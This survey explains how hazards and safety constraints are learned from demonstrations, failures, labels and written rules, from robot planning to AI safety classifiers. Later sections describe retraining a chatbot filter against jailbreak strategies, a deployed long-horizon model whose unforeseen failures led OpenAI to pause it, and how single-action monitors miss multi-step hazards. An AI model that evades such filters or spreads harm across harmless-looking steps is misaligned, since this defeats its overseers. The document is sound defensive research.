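| none yet | every fact and its opposite, so never | nothing |
| works: hand empty, block clear, on table, lamp on | hand empty, clear, on table, lamp on | nothing |
| works: the same with the lamp off | hand empty, clear, on table | nothing |
| fails: hand full, block clear, on table, lamp on | no change | hand empty |
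| fails: hand empty, block in the middle of a tower, lamp on | no change | hand empty, and either clear or on table |

In these candidate elimination updates, a success loosens the cautious rule and a failure tightens the permissive one. Either of two missing facts could explain the last failure, so the permissive boundary splits into two rules. The cautious rule now allows the action in two of the 16 possible states, and the permissive rules together allow it in six, so four states remain unresolved.

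The learner treats effects in a similar way. An action's effects must include every fact that changed and can include only facts that held afterwards. The lamp was on both before and after the first demonstration, so switching it on could still be an effect of picking up a block. The second demonstration rules this out.

Aineto and Scala build two models from these boundaries. The *sound* model uses the cautious preconditions, so every step it permits works and has the predicted result. It can be used before all the effects are known. For example, after one demonstration it allows the action only when the lamp is already on, so it makes no difference whether the action would switch the lamp on. The *complete* model allows an action whenever any surviving rule does, and it lists every result that the surviving rules predict. The complete model contains every plan that exists, so a planner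 that finds none there can stop searching.

Aineto and Scala proved that, for the demonstrations received, no other sound model permits more than their sound model, and no other complete model permits less than their complete model. The result for the sound model is the planning version of El-Yaniv and Wiener's result about the unanimous learner.

"Sound" means only that an action will do what the model predicts. A command that successfully wipes the wrong disk is executable, and demonstrating it would teach the learner to permit it. To use this method for hazards, a developer would have to record harmful actions as failures even when they execute successfully.

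### What failed attempts add

Aineto and Scala tested the two models on four domains from a planning competition. They solved 20 random problems in each domain with an existing planner and recorded every step as a success. To collect failures, they tried random actions in the states along the plans. The original domains were too easy, because problems after the second added no new successes. They therefore added irrelevant parameters to the actions, which increased the number of distinct demonstrations by a factor of 10 to 30.

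| Domain | Successes | Failures | F1 score if every action is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 66 | 882 | 0.13 |
| Driverlog | 169 | 903 | 0.27 |
| Miconic | 138 | 381 | 0.42 |
| Satellite | 64 | 166 | 0.44 |

The experiments used half of the demonstrations for learning and half for testing. The measure was the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of allowed actions that work) with recall (the share of working actions that are allowed). The sound model always has perfect precision, and the complete model always has perfect recall.

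Only the complete model benefits from failures, which tighten its preconditions. It generally scored higher early in learning, but the sound model overtook it after more demonstrations. The complete model did best in Miconic and Satellite, while the sound model did best in domains such as Blocks, where failures greatly outnumber successes. Aineto and Scala explain that actions in such domains tend to have strict preconditions, which are closer to the sound model's.

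The F1 score accounts for part of this pattern. Before any demonstrations, the complete model allows everything and gets the score in the last column, while the sound model allows nothing and scores zero. The complete model therefore starts ahead, and by more in domains with fewer failures. F1 also weights the two kinds of error equally. If failure is dangerous, a high F1 score is a poor reason to carry out the complete model's plans, though they can still be useful for choosing what to test next.

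The experiment tested the learner in the realisable case, using demonstrations from domains whose preconditions have exactly the form that VSLAM assumes. Every fact was observed and every outcome was recorded correctly. Failures in the simulator also did no harm, whereas a developer cannot collect hundreds of failed attempts on a production database without risking damage.

Strict elimination can remove the true rule because of one recording error. If a faulty sensor reports, after the four demonstrations above, that the robot picked up a covered block from the table, both boundaries become "hand empty and on table". VSLAM would accept this rule as the true one because no other rule remains.

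Aineto and Scala left noisy demonstrations to future work and planned to build on a 1992 method by Norton and Hirsh. Earlier action-model learners such as AMAN accept noisy data, but they keep only the best-scoring model instead of all the consistent ones. A planner therefore can't use them to identify the steps on which the consistent models disagree.

### What a detour reveals about danger

People who teach robots rarely demonstrate failures, since a failure may be a crash. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, showed how a learner can infer unsafe behaviour from safe demonstrations alone. Suppose a robot's operator always takes the shortest safe route. If the operator drives around a patch of floor instead of straight across it, something on the straight line must be unsafe. In general, if a demonstration is the best safe way to meet some objective,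 such as minimising distance, any trajectory that does better on that objective and obeys all the known constraints must break an unknown one.

The method has four steps:

1. It labels every grid cell on the demonstrated route safe.
2. It samples cheaper trajectories that the robot could physically follow between the same start and goal. Each time, it changes the current trajectory in a random direction by a random amount, keeping the result cheaper than the demonstration.
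3. It records that each cheaper trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell.
4. It uses an integer program, a search over yes-or-no variables, to find sets of unsafe cells that fit all of these records.

A record that "at least one of these cells is unsafe" is weak evidence. If a lower-cost route crosses three cells whose status is unknown, the record rules out only the one in eight candidate sets in which all three are safe. If the lower-cost route differs from a safe one in a single cell, that cell must be unsafe, and the record rules out half of the candidates. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstrated route fixed and vary short pieces of it.

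To find the cells that are guaranteed unsafe, the method temporarily labels each undecided cell "safe", as Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt's learner would, and uses the solver to check whether any candidate set still fits.

Chou and colleagues illustrate the gain with a 5-by-5 grid that has a U-shaped unsafe region. Any of the 25 cells could be unsafe, so there are initially 2²⁵ (about 34 million) candidate unsafe sets. The robot can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and each demonstration is a shortest safe path.

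| Demonstrations | Cells not yet visited | Candidates left, using safe routes only | Candidates left, adding inferred unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the safe routes alone don't determine whether any of the eight unvisited cells is safe. With the inferred routes, six are guaranteed unsafe, and so is at least one of the other two. No further demonstration can show which of those two is unsafe, or whether both are, because every shortcut through one also passes through the other.

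Narrowing the candidates from 256 to three does not change the behaviour of a robot that avoids every cell that might be unsafe. Marking an extra unvisited cell unsafe never contradicts a record of either kind, so the method can never prove that an unvisited cell is safe, and the robot stays out of the same eight cells with or without the inferred routes. The inferred routes do help a robot that avoids only cells known to be unsafe, because without them it would avoid none of the eight. They also help a developer locate the danger. Proving that unvisited cells are safe requires a more restricted concept class.

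### Where the inference stops

Even unlimited demonstrations may leave most of an unsafe region unclassified. Chou and colleagues proved that the method can establish with certainty that a state is unsafe only if it lies within one time step's travel of the region's edge. To identify one state on a forbidden trajectory as unsafe, the method must establish that all the others on it are safe, including those immediately before and after. It cannot do this deeper inside the region, where those neighbouring states are also unsafe.

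The choice of cost function can further limit which hazards a learner can infer from demonstrations. If cost is distance, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no information about the area beside it. In this case, the learner can infer a hazard only if a path shorter than a demonstrated one would cross it.

Converting continuous motion to a grid can also cause errors. In a car simulation, the method labelled some safe cells as guaranteed unsafe. It had sampled a trajectory at too few points, so it missed the unsafe cell that the car had crossed and marked a safe one instead. Chou and colleagues proved a limit on how far such errors can lie from the real unsafe region. These errors do not occur if the grid lines up with the region's edges and the samples include a point in every cell that the trajectory crosses.

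The method worked better with a suitable feature. A simulated robot had to cross hilly ground without slipping, and it slipped on slopes steeper than a certain threshold. From one demonstration, the method recovered this threshold as precisely as its grid allowed. The experimenters had supplied steepness as the feature, and learning a single threshold is one of the easiest cases in theory.

The basic method assumes that the operator finds the lowest-cost safe route. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 10% above that minimum, only trajectories with less than about 91% of the demonstration's cost are certain to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues used probabilities instead when people steered a car in a driving simulator. They treated trajectories below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability of being unsafe steadily to zero at 100%. The average error was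 the highest in any of their experiments, and this version does not guarantee that its unsafe set is correct.

The method also assumes that the operator knows every hazard and has no other reason for a detour. An operator who doesn't know that a bridge is weak will drive over it, and the learner will label the bridge safe. The learner will also infer a hazard at a safe bridge if the operator avoids it out of habit.

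### Guarantees when the cost is uncertain

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, relaxed two of these assumptions. A demonstration only has to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would reduce its cost while keeping it safe. The learner also does not need to know the exact cost function.

The method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution must satisfy. A string pulled tight around a post bends only where it touches the post. Similarly, if the demonstrator is minimizing distance, a bend in the demonstrated route shows that the route touches the edge of an unsafe region there. The learner can therefore find the edge without sampling shorter routes.

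The learner now considers only a restricted class of unsafe regions, such as boxes with unknown edges. It considers every combination of box edges and cost weights that satisfies the KKT conditions for all the demonstrations. A state is guaranteed safe if all the boxes in these combinations exclude it, and guaranteed unsafe if they all contain it. Unlike the grid method, this one can prove that unvisited states are safe.

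By the 2020 paper's conservativeness theorem, both guarantees are correct if the true region has the assumed form. The demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions for the true region, so that region remains a candidate, and the rest of the proof is the same as for the unanimous learner. If the cost is uncertain, the true cost must also be among those considered. Considering more possible costs can then only increase the number of disputed states.

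How much an uncertain cost function hurts learning depends on what behaviour the candidate functions can explain. In one example, the function had two unknown weights, which could be negative. The same detours could then come from an operator who wanted a long route and had no obstacle to avoid, so the learner could guarantee nothing. In another example, the function had 20 unknown weights, but all were positive. Every candidate operator therefore preferred shorter movements, and the learner recovered the whole region.

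Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed robot arm that serves drinks. The arm has to avoid the bar and the cabinet, hold the glass upright and keep a polite distance from the customer. From five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the method recovered the safe and unsafe sets, which depended on 15 unknown numbers. The earlier sampling approach did not learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. The method succeeded even though the demonstrations were only roughly optimal, a case the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

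A second test used six simulated flights of a drone between buildings, with 23 unknown numbers and uncertain cost weights. The learner first modelled the obstacle as one box, then added another when no single box could explain the flights. Adding a box is a useful response to an empty version space, but it happens only if a demonstrated route bends around the second building. Otherwise one box explains all the flights, and the learner can declare the second building's location guaranteed safe. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because the true region has two boxes and the hypothesis class allows only one.

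### Failures and states that lead to failure

Many later methods use *inverse constraint learning*. A learner first trains a policy to maximize reward. It then looks for a constraint that forbids what this policy does but allows what the expert did, and retrains the policy under that constraint. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) asked what such a constraint represents.

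Suppose an expert drives through a forest and must not hit a tree. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. A car one metre from a tree at high speed is not in that set, but no steering or braking can prevent the collision. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which failure is inevitable, including the failures themselves. A successful expert never enters the tube. The best behaviour is therefore the same whether the rule forbids only the collision or the whole tube, so demonstrations of that behaviour can't show which rule the expert had in mind.

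Qadri and colleagues proved that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning returns the tube:

1. With no constraint, the learner's policy includes some randomness and visits every state with positive probability.
2. The expert's policy is also partly random, so it visits every state outside the tube but none inside it.
3. The best classifier for separating the learner's states from the expert's assigns an infinite score to exactly the states that only the learner visits, which are the states in the tube.

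In version-space terms, both the failure set and the tube fit the demonstrations, and this learner selects the broader rule. That selection depends mostly on step 2, which assumes that the expert visits every state that could be safe. With few demonstrations, the classifier would also label safe states as unsafe if the expert happened not to visit them.

The 2018 grid method treats doomed states differently. If its assumptions hold, it never classifies a state as guaranteed unsafe before failure has occurred, because one of the candidate failure sets is the true one, which excludes that state. It can't classify the state as guaranteed safe either, because no expert passes through it, so the state's status remains unresolved.

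Qadri and colleagues tested their result with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction quickly, while the other had less than half as much control. The learner received demonstrations for about 200 pairs of start and goal. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a standard numerical method had computed. The constraint was larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the experts rarely visited. The experts were trained programs that had access to the obstacle's exact position, so the experiment assumes fully informed demonstrators.

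Whether a developer can reuse a learned constraint on another robot depends on how agile the two robots are. A constraint learned from a very agile robot is close to the true failure set, and a less agile robot can use it if its planner works out which states would lead to a failure for that robot. A constraint learned from a clumsy robot makes an agile one too cautious, because it forbids states from which the agile robot could easily recover. Transferring a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a clumsy one also causes false alarms, because the clumsy robot keeps its distance from states that were themselves only close to failure.

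These results assume that the new robot plans ahead. After a transfer from an agile robot to a clumsy one, a monitor that checks only the current state could raise the alarm too late to prevent a collision. Software agents could have a similar problem. An administrator with a recent backup can safely run a risky migration, but a rule learned from that administrator's logs may permit the same command on a system without a backup.

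Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. They have not tested this. The combined rule would leave out states that are dangerous for only some of the machines, but it would also leave out any hazard that at least one group of experts did not know about.

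### Asking for informative demonstrations

A learner can reduce the number of demonstrations by choosing where they start and end. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use a *Gaussian process*, which represents uncertainty about an unknown function, to describe where the edge of the unsafe region might be. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

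1. It draws several possible edges that fit the demonstrations so far.
2. On each one, it finds the point where it is most uncertain.
3. It picks a start and a goal such that the shortest safe route between them should press against the edge at that point.
4. It asks for a demonstration between them and updates its estimate.

In ordinary active learning, the learner asks whether the uncertain point is safe. Here it asks for a route, so nobody has to enter the unsafe region to answer.

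Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They report accuracy as a share of test points, which corresponds to the following numbers of errors.

| Simulated robot and unsafe region | Points tested | Errors with chosen routes | Errors with random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, region 1 | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Wheeled robot, region 2 | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Wheeled robot, region 3 | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
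| Drone, hourglass-shaped region | 27,000 | about 219 | about 1,558 |

When points were chosen at random, the wheeled robot's errors were mainly near the edges of the regions, where the algorithm selects points to be labelled. Qiu and colleagues also tested a real seven-jointed arm and report fewer errors there too, although they give no overall accuracy. The accuracy figures combine missed hazards and false alarms, so they don't show how many unsafe points the learner would have allowed.

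The experiments assume that the cost function is known, that demonstrators always supply a locally optimal route, and that asking for a demonstration is harmless. The algorithm accepts some starting points that it estimates are only 30% likely to be safe. This is harmless in a simulation, but with a physical robot somebody would have to check each proposed start and goal first.

### Learning how the robot moves as well

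Methods that infer constraints from the higher-reward routes an expert did not take all depend on knowing what the robot could have done instead. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows the robot's dynamics. The method fits a dynamics model to the expert's movements, then uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward and treats these as examples of forbidden behaviour. A neural network learns the constraint from the generated examples and from KKT-style conditions on the real ones.

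Zhang and colleagues' method never requires the robot to carry out an unsafe trajectory. Many earlier methods for unknown dynamics let the robot explore, which can break the constraint during training. The main method that works from a fixed dataset needs recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint. Zhang and colleagues report that their method recovers constraints more accurately in simulation than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets, and that it leads to safer behaviour afterwards.

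However, errors in the dynamics model become errors in the labels. Suppose the expert drives around an icy corner because the car would slide off, but the model was trained without data from icy roads. The model predicts that cutting the corner would be quicker, so the learner marks the corner as forbidden, although the expert was only avoiding a slow route. If the model instead underestimates how fast the car can cross a forbidden field, it predicts little benefit from the shortcut, and the learner gets no evidence that the field is forbidden. Staying close to the demonstrations limits such errors, because the model has data there, but it also limits how far from the expert's routes the method can find hazards.

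The method assumes that the expert's behaviour is locally optimal and, in its main version, that the reward is known. It also returns a single neural network, which does not show where other constraints that fit the data would differ from it.

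## Experiments with hazard classifiers, and the record of deployed systems

The hazard classifiers that AI companies deploy are mostly neural networks, which don't keep a version space. Training picks one network out of the vast number that would fit the same labels, and it doesn't show where the others would disagree. A confidence score doesn't show this either, because a network can be very confident about an action that another network, equally accurate on the training data, would classify differently. Developers therefore have to run experiments to find out how such a classifier extends a few labels to new cases.

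### One example of each kind of misuse

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a chatbot's safety filter can adapt to new kinds of misuse. They showed the filter a few successful examples of each of six known strategies for getting harmful answers out of a chatbot. They then measured the success rates of new attempts of the same kind and of unseen variants of each kind, and how often the chatbot refused harmless questions.

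The best of their five methods has four steps:

1. The developer collects one or more successful attempts of each kind.
2. A language model writes 1,000 imitations for each kind, keeping the style of an original but changing the harmful request.
3. The developer retrains the filter, itself a language model, on the originals, the imitations and a set of harmless questions.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it was before.

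With one example of each kind, the success rate fell on average by 99.6% for attempts of the same kind and by 93.6% for the variants. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, about 1 in 500 of the same kind and 1 in 31 of the variants would still succeed. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues note that part of this result may come from training the filter on questions from the same collection as the test questions.

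A single example can achieve this much because the imitations add an assumption about which features matter. They vary the request and keep the style, so the filter learns that the style is the hazard and the topic is irrelevant. Candidate elimination similarly discards a feature of the first hazardous example as irrelevant when a second one lacks it. Here, though, a language model generates the further examples, and the developer trusts it to vary the right features. Generating more imitations greatly improved the best method.

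Another of the five methods had a language model write text patterns that match the known attempts. With one example of each kind of attempt, it also cut the success rate of attempts of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its advantage on the variants. A text pattern is a narrow hazard rule and has the same weakness as the rules in S.

All the variants belonged to the six kinds that the filter had already seen, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against a seventh. The method also depends on somebody detecting successful misuse afterwards. In the experiment another language model did this, and its verdicts counted as correct. A kind of harm that the detector doesn't recognise would never become an example. The chatbots and filters date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

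Google has applied a related idea to advertising. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe a classifier that retrieves examples and adds them to a language model's input, which avoids retraining the model for each new pattern of violation. They report that this lets Google act against a new pattern within days.

### Forty failures in a forest

Physical hazards are harder to imitate on demand. In *GAFT*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let a wheeled rover drive through a forest and recorded a hazard only when an obstacle immobilised it and a person had to intervene. This happened in 40 runs, 29 with long, pale fallen logs and 11 with short, dark pieces of wood that stuck up from the ground. The camera frames from just before these failures gave 124 hazardous examples, and uninterrupted driving gave 2,817 normal ones.

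Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on one type of obstacle and tested them on the other. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but weights recall more heavily, because a missed log can damage the rover while a false alarm only stops it. Four standard methods for adapting a general image model to the labels produced classifiers that scored between 0.83 and 0.95 in cross-validation on the obstacle type they were trained on. On the other type they scored between 0.004 and 0.028, whereas flagging every frame would have scored about 0.18. In 70% to 90% of these tests, they missed every hazardous frame.

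The labels can't prevent this, because they record that the rover got stuck but not which part of the picture was responsible. If all the hazardous frames contain pale logs, "long and pale" fits them as well as "low, solid and close to the wheels" does. Xu and colleagues say their results are consistent with shortcuts of this kind, although the experiment doesn't identify which cues the classifiers used. More frames of the same logs wouldn't help a classifier much in learning what makes a *new* type of obstacle dangerous, because the benchmark would still contain only two types.

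GAFT adds the missing assumption before it uses any hazard labels. It trains the image model to attend to things that rise between 5 and 50 centimetres above the ground, especially those close to the camera. This training uses 15,223 pictures with depth measurements, which another research team had collected with a legged robot. GAFT then fits a simple classifier to the labelled frames. The extra training raised the average F2 score on the unseen obstacle type from 0.061 to 0.376.

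That is a large improvement on a poor result. The classifier still found only 36% of the hazardous frames, although 75% of its alarms were correct. The average score also varied widely between ten training runs that differed only in their random starting points, and the best run reached 0.570. The assumption favours structures above the ground, so it would not help the method find a ditch or deep mud. Xu and colleagues tested the classifier only on recorded images, so they don't know whether a rover using it would get stuck less often.

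### A certificate for the training data

A developer can also leave the network's individual judgements uncertain and use a small random sample to limit their overall error. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, do this for an agent that learns by imitating recorded runs, some of which exceed a limit on unsafe behaviour. Their method works as follows:

1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one. A network learns a safety score from these comparisons.
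2. The network scores every recorded run.
3. The labeller judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs exceeded the limit.
4. A statistical test checks whether at most 25% of the highest-scoring 15% of runs are unsafe. If this group passes, the test moves on to a larger one, and it stops at the first failure.
5. The agent imitates the last group that passed. If no group passes, the method refuses to issue a certificate and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

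About 30 of the 200 labelled runs will fall in the top 15%. If slightly more than a quarter of that group were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe runs just under 10% of the time. The group therefore passes the test if at most four of the sampled runs are unsafe.

The method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a group in which more than 25% of runs are unsafe. This guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning it assumes nothing about how the runs arose or how good the score is. A useless score leads to more refusals, but the chance of a false certificate stays within the 10% limit. The proof requires only a random sample and correct labels.

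A certificate covers the training data, not the agent's later behaviour. Haroon and Fleming measured that behaviour in fifteen simulated tasks. The agents stayed within the limit on twelve, the same number as when they imitated every truly safe run. The method issued certificates for only four tasks, so the agent was safe without a certificate on eight of the twelve.

The 10% is a share of all attempts, including those that end in refusal. If slightly more than 25% of every candidate group is unsafe, the method will refuse in at least 90% of attempts, but every certificate it does issue will be wrong. A developer who sees a certificate therefore can't conclude that it has a 90% chance of being correct.

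Two hundred labels are also too few for a strict limit. If all 30 sampled runs in the top group were safe, the lowest limit the test could certify would be about 7.4%. To show with the same confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 of the actions approved by a classifier is hazardous, a developer would need about 2,300 randomly sampled approved actions, all labelled safe. Those labels would also have to be correct. In these experiments the simulator supplied the labels, so the test did not include labelling errors. If real labellers all overlooked a hazard, the test would still certify a set of runs that contained it.

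### Writing the rule down

A developer who already knows that a worker on a scaffold needs a guardrail could state that rule instead of collecting pictures of accidents. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue that hazards in general should be specified this way, because people define a hazard by reasoning about it and nobody can list every instance. Whether a scene is hazardous also depends on context, and the definitions change over time. A classifier that reads rules could, in principle, apply a new regulation on the day it takes effect.

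Their dataset pairs 3,006 photographs of traffic, building sites and warehouses with 54 safety rules, mainly from workplace regulations and road law. The rules form fifteen sets, five for each setting. For each photograph and rule set, a model that accepts both images and text must answer "complied", "violated" or "not applicable". The main experiments use LLaVA-1.5, a small model by 2026 standards. The performance measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers.

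| Setting | Rules alone | Rules and about 4,000 human labels | Rules and labels chosen by active learning | Human labels used in active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1,054 |
| Construction | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1,362 |
| Warehouse | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1,246 |

With rules alone, the model answered only 60% of traffic cases and about 40% of building-site and warehouse cases correctly. "Not applicable" is the right answer for about 60% of the whole dataset, so always giving that answer would have been at least as accurate overall. Asking the model to explain its answers helped, but accuracy on building sites and in warehouses still reached only about 50%. The best of the other models Ng and colleagues tried had an average macro F1 of 0.64 with rules alone. These results are stronger evidence for combining rules with examples than for replacing examples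 with rules.

The active learner asks the model each question in two wordings. If the answers differ, or the model reports low confidence, a person supplies the label. Otherwise the learner uses the model's answer as the label. This reduced the number of human labels by 66% to 74%. However, if the model confidently makes the same mistake under both wordings, the mistake enters the training data unchecked.

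In the first round of active learning, people labelled between 863 and 1,008 cases in each setting. Macro F1 rose by four to seven points when they also explained in words why a scene did or didn't comply. An explanation specifies whether the problem in a picture of a worker with chemicals is the missing mask or the missing gloves, which a label alone leaves unclear.

Ng and colleagues didn't test the main advantage they claim for rules. The training and test photographs use the same 54 rules, so the scores don't show how well the trained model would follow a new one. They also removed clauses containing "except" or "unless" from the regulations to make each rule clear. For an agent with access to a company's systems, whether an action is hazardous often depends on such exceptions. For example, deleting a branch is hazardous unless its owner has agreed.

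### Classifiers that read a policy

Chatbot developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a policy written by the developer using them and classify text under it. That developer can revise the policy without retraining the models. In its announcement, OpenAI contrasts this approach with training a classifier to infer a boundary from many labelled examples.

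OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of classification under several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. This measure is strict, since a classifier that is right 88% of the time on each of six independent policies would also score about 46%. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

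Later work makes the policy easier to change. *LPG* (2026) argues that developers can't list all the constraints before training, and that constraints change faster than anyone can retrain a model. *SingGuard* (2026) lets an operator narrow, broaden or add rules while the classifier is in use. The four-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* (2026) judges agents' behaviour against user-written rules. It was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a model can still misapply a written policy.

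These classifiers are still trained on labelled examples. SingGuard learns from labelled cases paired with the rules in force. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained the internal tool behind its models on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgements. In such training, the model learns from examples how to apply a policy in general, while the policy defines what counts as hazardous in a particular product.

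### What each form of teaching leaves out

In the four-feature example, the sentence "unapproved transfers of data are hazardous" replaces four labels, one for each action with both U and E. A developer can write it before any leak has happened. A written rule can also join two unrelated hazards with "or", without a long search through a richer hypothesis class. But someone must have thought of the hazard first. A written list that omits data leaks identifies them no better than labels from people who have never heard of one.

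Examples clarify what the words in a rule mean. A classifier can learn from a few labelled cases how much a user permits when asking an agent to clean up some code. Examples can also reveal hazards that the rule-writer did not foresee. If an incident harms somebody and no rule covers it, the developer learns that a rule is missing.

Rules extracted from examples can leave out important conditions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents' safety predictors given a full policy with those given only rules drawn from training cases. In its example, the full rule for publishing a report allows only an aggregate summary without personal identifiers, while the extracted rule might only require the agent to black out restricted fields. A table of individual patients with their names blacked out could satisfy the extracted rule but break the full one.

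When experts are scarce, a developer can reserve them for difficult cases. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a method from Google that does this. A language model first labels a large pool of data as "hazardous" or "safe". Similar items are then grouped, and experts label items from the groups where the two labels overlap. The developer retrains the model on the experts' labels and repeats the process, tracking how closely the model agrees with the experts. According to this second-hand account, the method reduced training data by a factor of up to 10,000 without making the model worse.

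Such a method can refine a boundary that the language model has already roughly found. The experts also need some random items from the groups that show no conflict, because labels can agree and still be wrong, as when reviewers all overlook the same hazard.

### Experts who disagree

A small set of expert labels has to be reliable, but agreement between experts varies widely with the material. Researchers often measure it with *Cohen's κ*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts judging the behaviour of AI agents that operate phones gave the same label in 85% of 158 representative cases, with a κ of 0.75. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people labelled prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and κ was 0.55.

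Even the better of these figures is too low for strict elimination. When two experts disagree on a case that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 15% of cases means an average error rate of at least 7.5%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a set of 20 labels has a 79% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Some disagreements arise because people are judging different things. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares labels for a user's prompt with labels for the whole exchange, meaning the prompt and the chatbot's answer together. Two people and a language model all agreed on 90% of 1,050 exchanges. But the labels for prompts matched the labels for whole exchanges in only 57% to 63% of cases, mostly because the chatbot had answered a malicious prompt safely. Both labels can be correct, but a developer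 who mixes the two kinds in one training set will appear to have very noisy labels. The remedy is to decide whether an instance is a prompt or a whole exchange.

Vague or badly applied definitions cause other disagreements. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three language models labelled conversations using the same detailed definitions. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for the models. Some people had put conversations under a related category, such as financial harm, instead of checking each definition separately. The models' agreement doesn't prove they were right, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also reports disagreement between language models,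 with pairs of models giving conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in one dataset.

People also disagree because some know about harms that others don't notice. *DisaBench* (2026) examines how chatbots' answers can harm disabled people. Agreement between annotators was low (average κ = 0.31), and each annotator gave the most severe ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity and about *erasure*, in which an answer ignores disabled people altogether.

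Developers often clean such data by dropping every case on which the labellers disagree. In *DisaBench*, that would have removed almost half of the harmful answers. The annotators agreed on 382 answers and marked about 67 of them harmful. A fifth person then judged the 143 disputed answers and found another 57 harmful ones. That person's verdicts are also open to dispute, but a classifier trained without those cases would have learned mainly about harms that all the annotators recognised. Marking the disputed cases "unknown" is safer, because the learner then abstains on similar cases and somebody with relevant experience can review them.

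Relabelling a dataset can help, though the gain may be modest. When *Paved with True Intents* replaced a dataset's original labels with those of its own annotators, the average F1 score on new data rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

### When "safe" changes its meaning

Labels can also go out of date. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened. They start from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Writers on AI have since extended the word to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as effects on mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli don't take a position on whether this is progress overall.

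A version-space learner assumes that one fixed concept produced all its labels. If the concept only widens, every old "hazardous" label stays correct, but some old "safe" labels become wrong. For example, a labeller might mark a chatbot's reply safe because it could cause no injury, and the developer might later decide that flattering a lonely user into dependence is also a hazard. The outdated label can then make G, the set of most general hypotheses consistent with the labels, too narrow, so a developer who acts on G can miss hazards. Safe labels should therefore be stored with their date and the definition the labeller used, and the developer should recheck them first when the definition widens.

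A written policy is easier to update, because the developer can change a sentence. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts those policies as it learns how people use the models. This resembles acting on G at first and unblocking behaviour later as safe examples come in.

### Were the developers' lists of hazards complete?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI had tested the model and restricted who could use it, but still expected that some problems might remain. Its staff then saw new kinds of failure that none of the existing tests had captured, and the company paused access.

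OpenAI used these failures to build new tests and improve the model's training. It also added monitoring of whole *trajectories*, the full sequences of actions in a run, and gave users more visibility and control before it restored limited access. The change in monitoring may matter more than the additional examples. A monitor that judges one action at a time can't represent a hazard made up of several harmless-looking steps, however many single actions people label. A monitor that judges whole trajectories can learn such a hazard because each of its examples includes all the steps.

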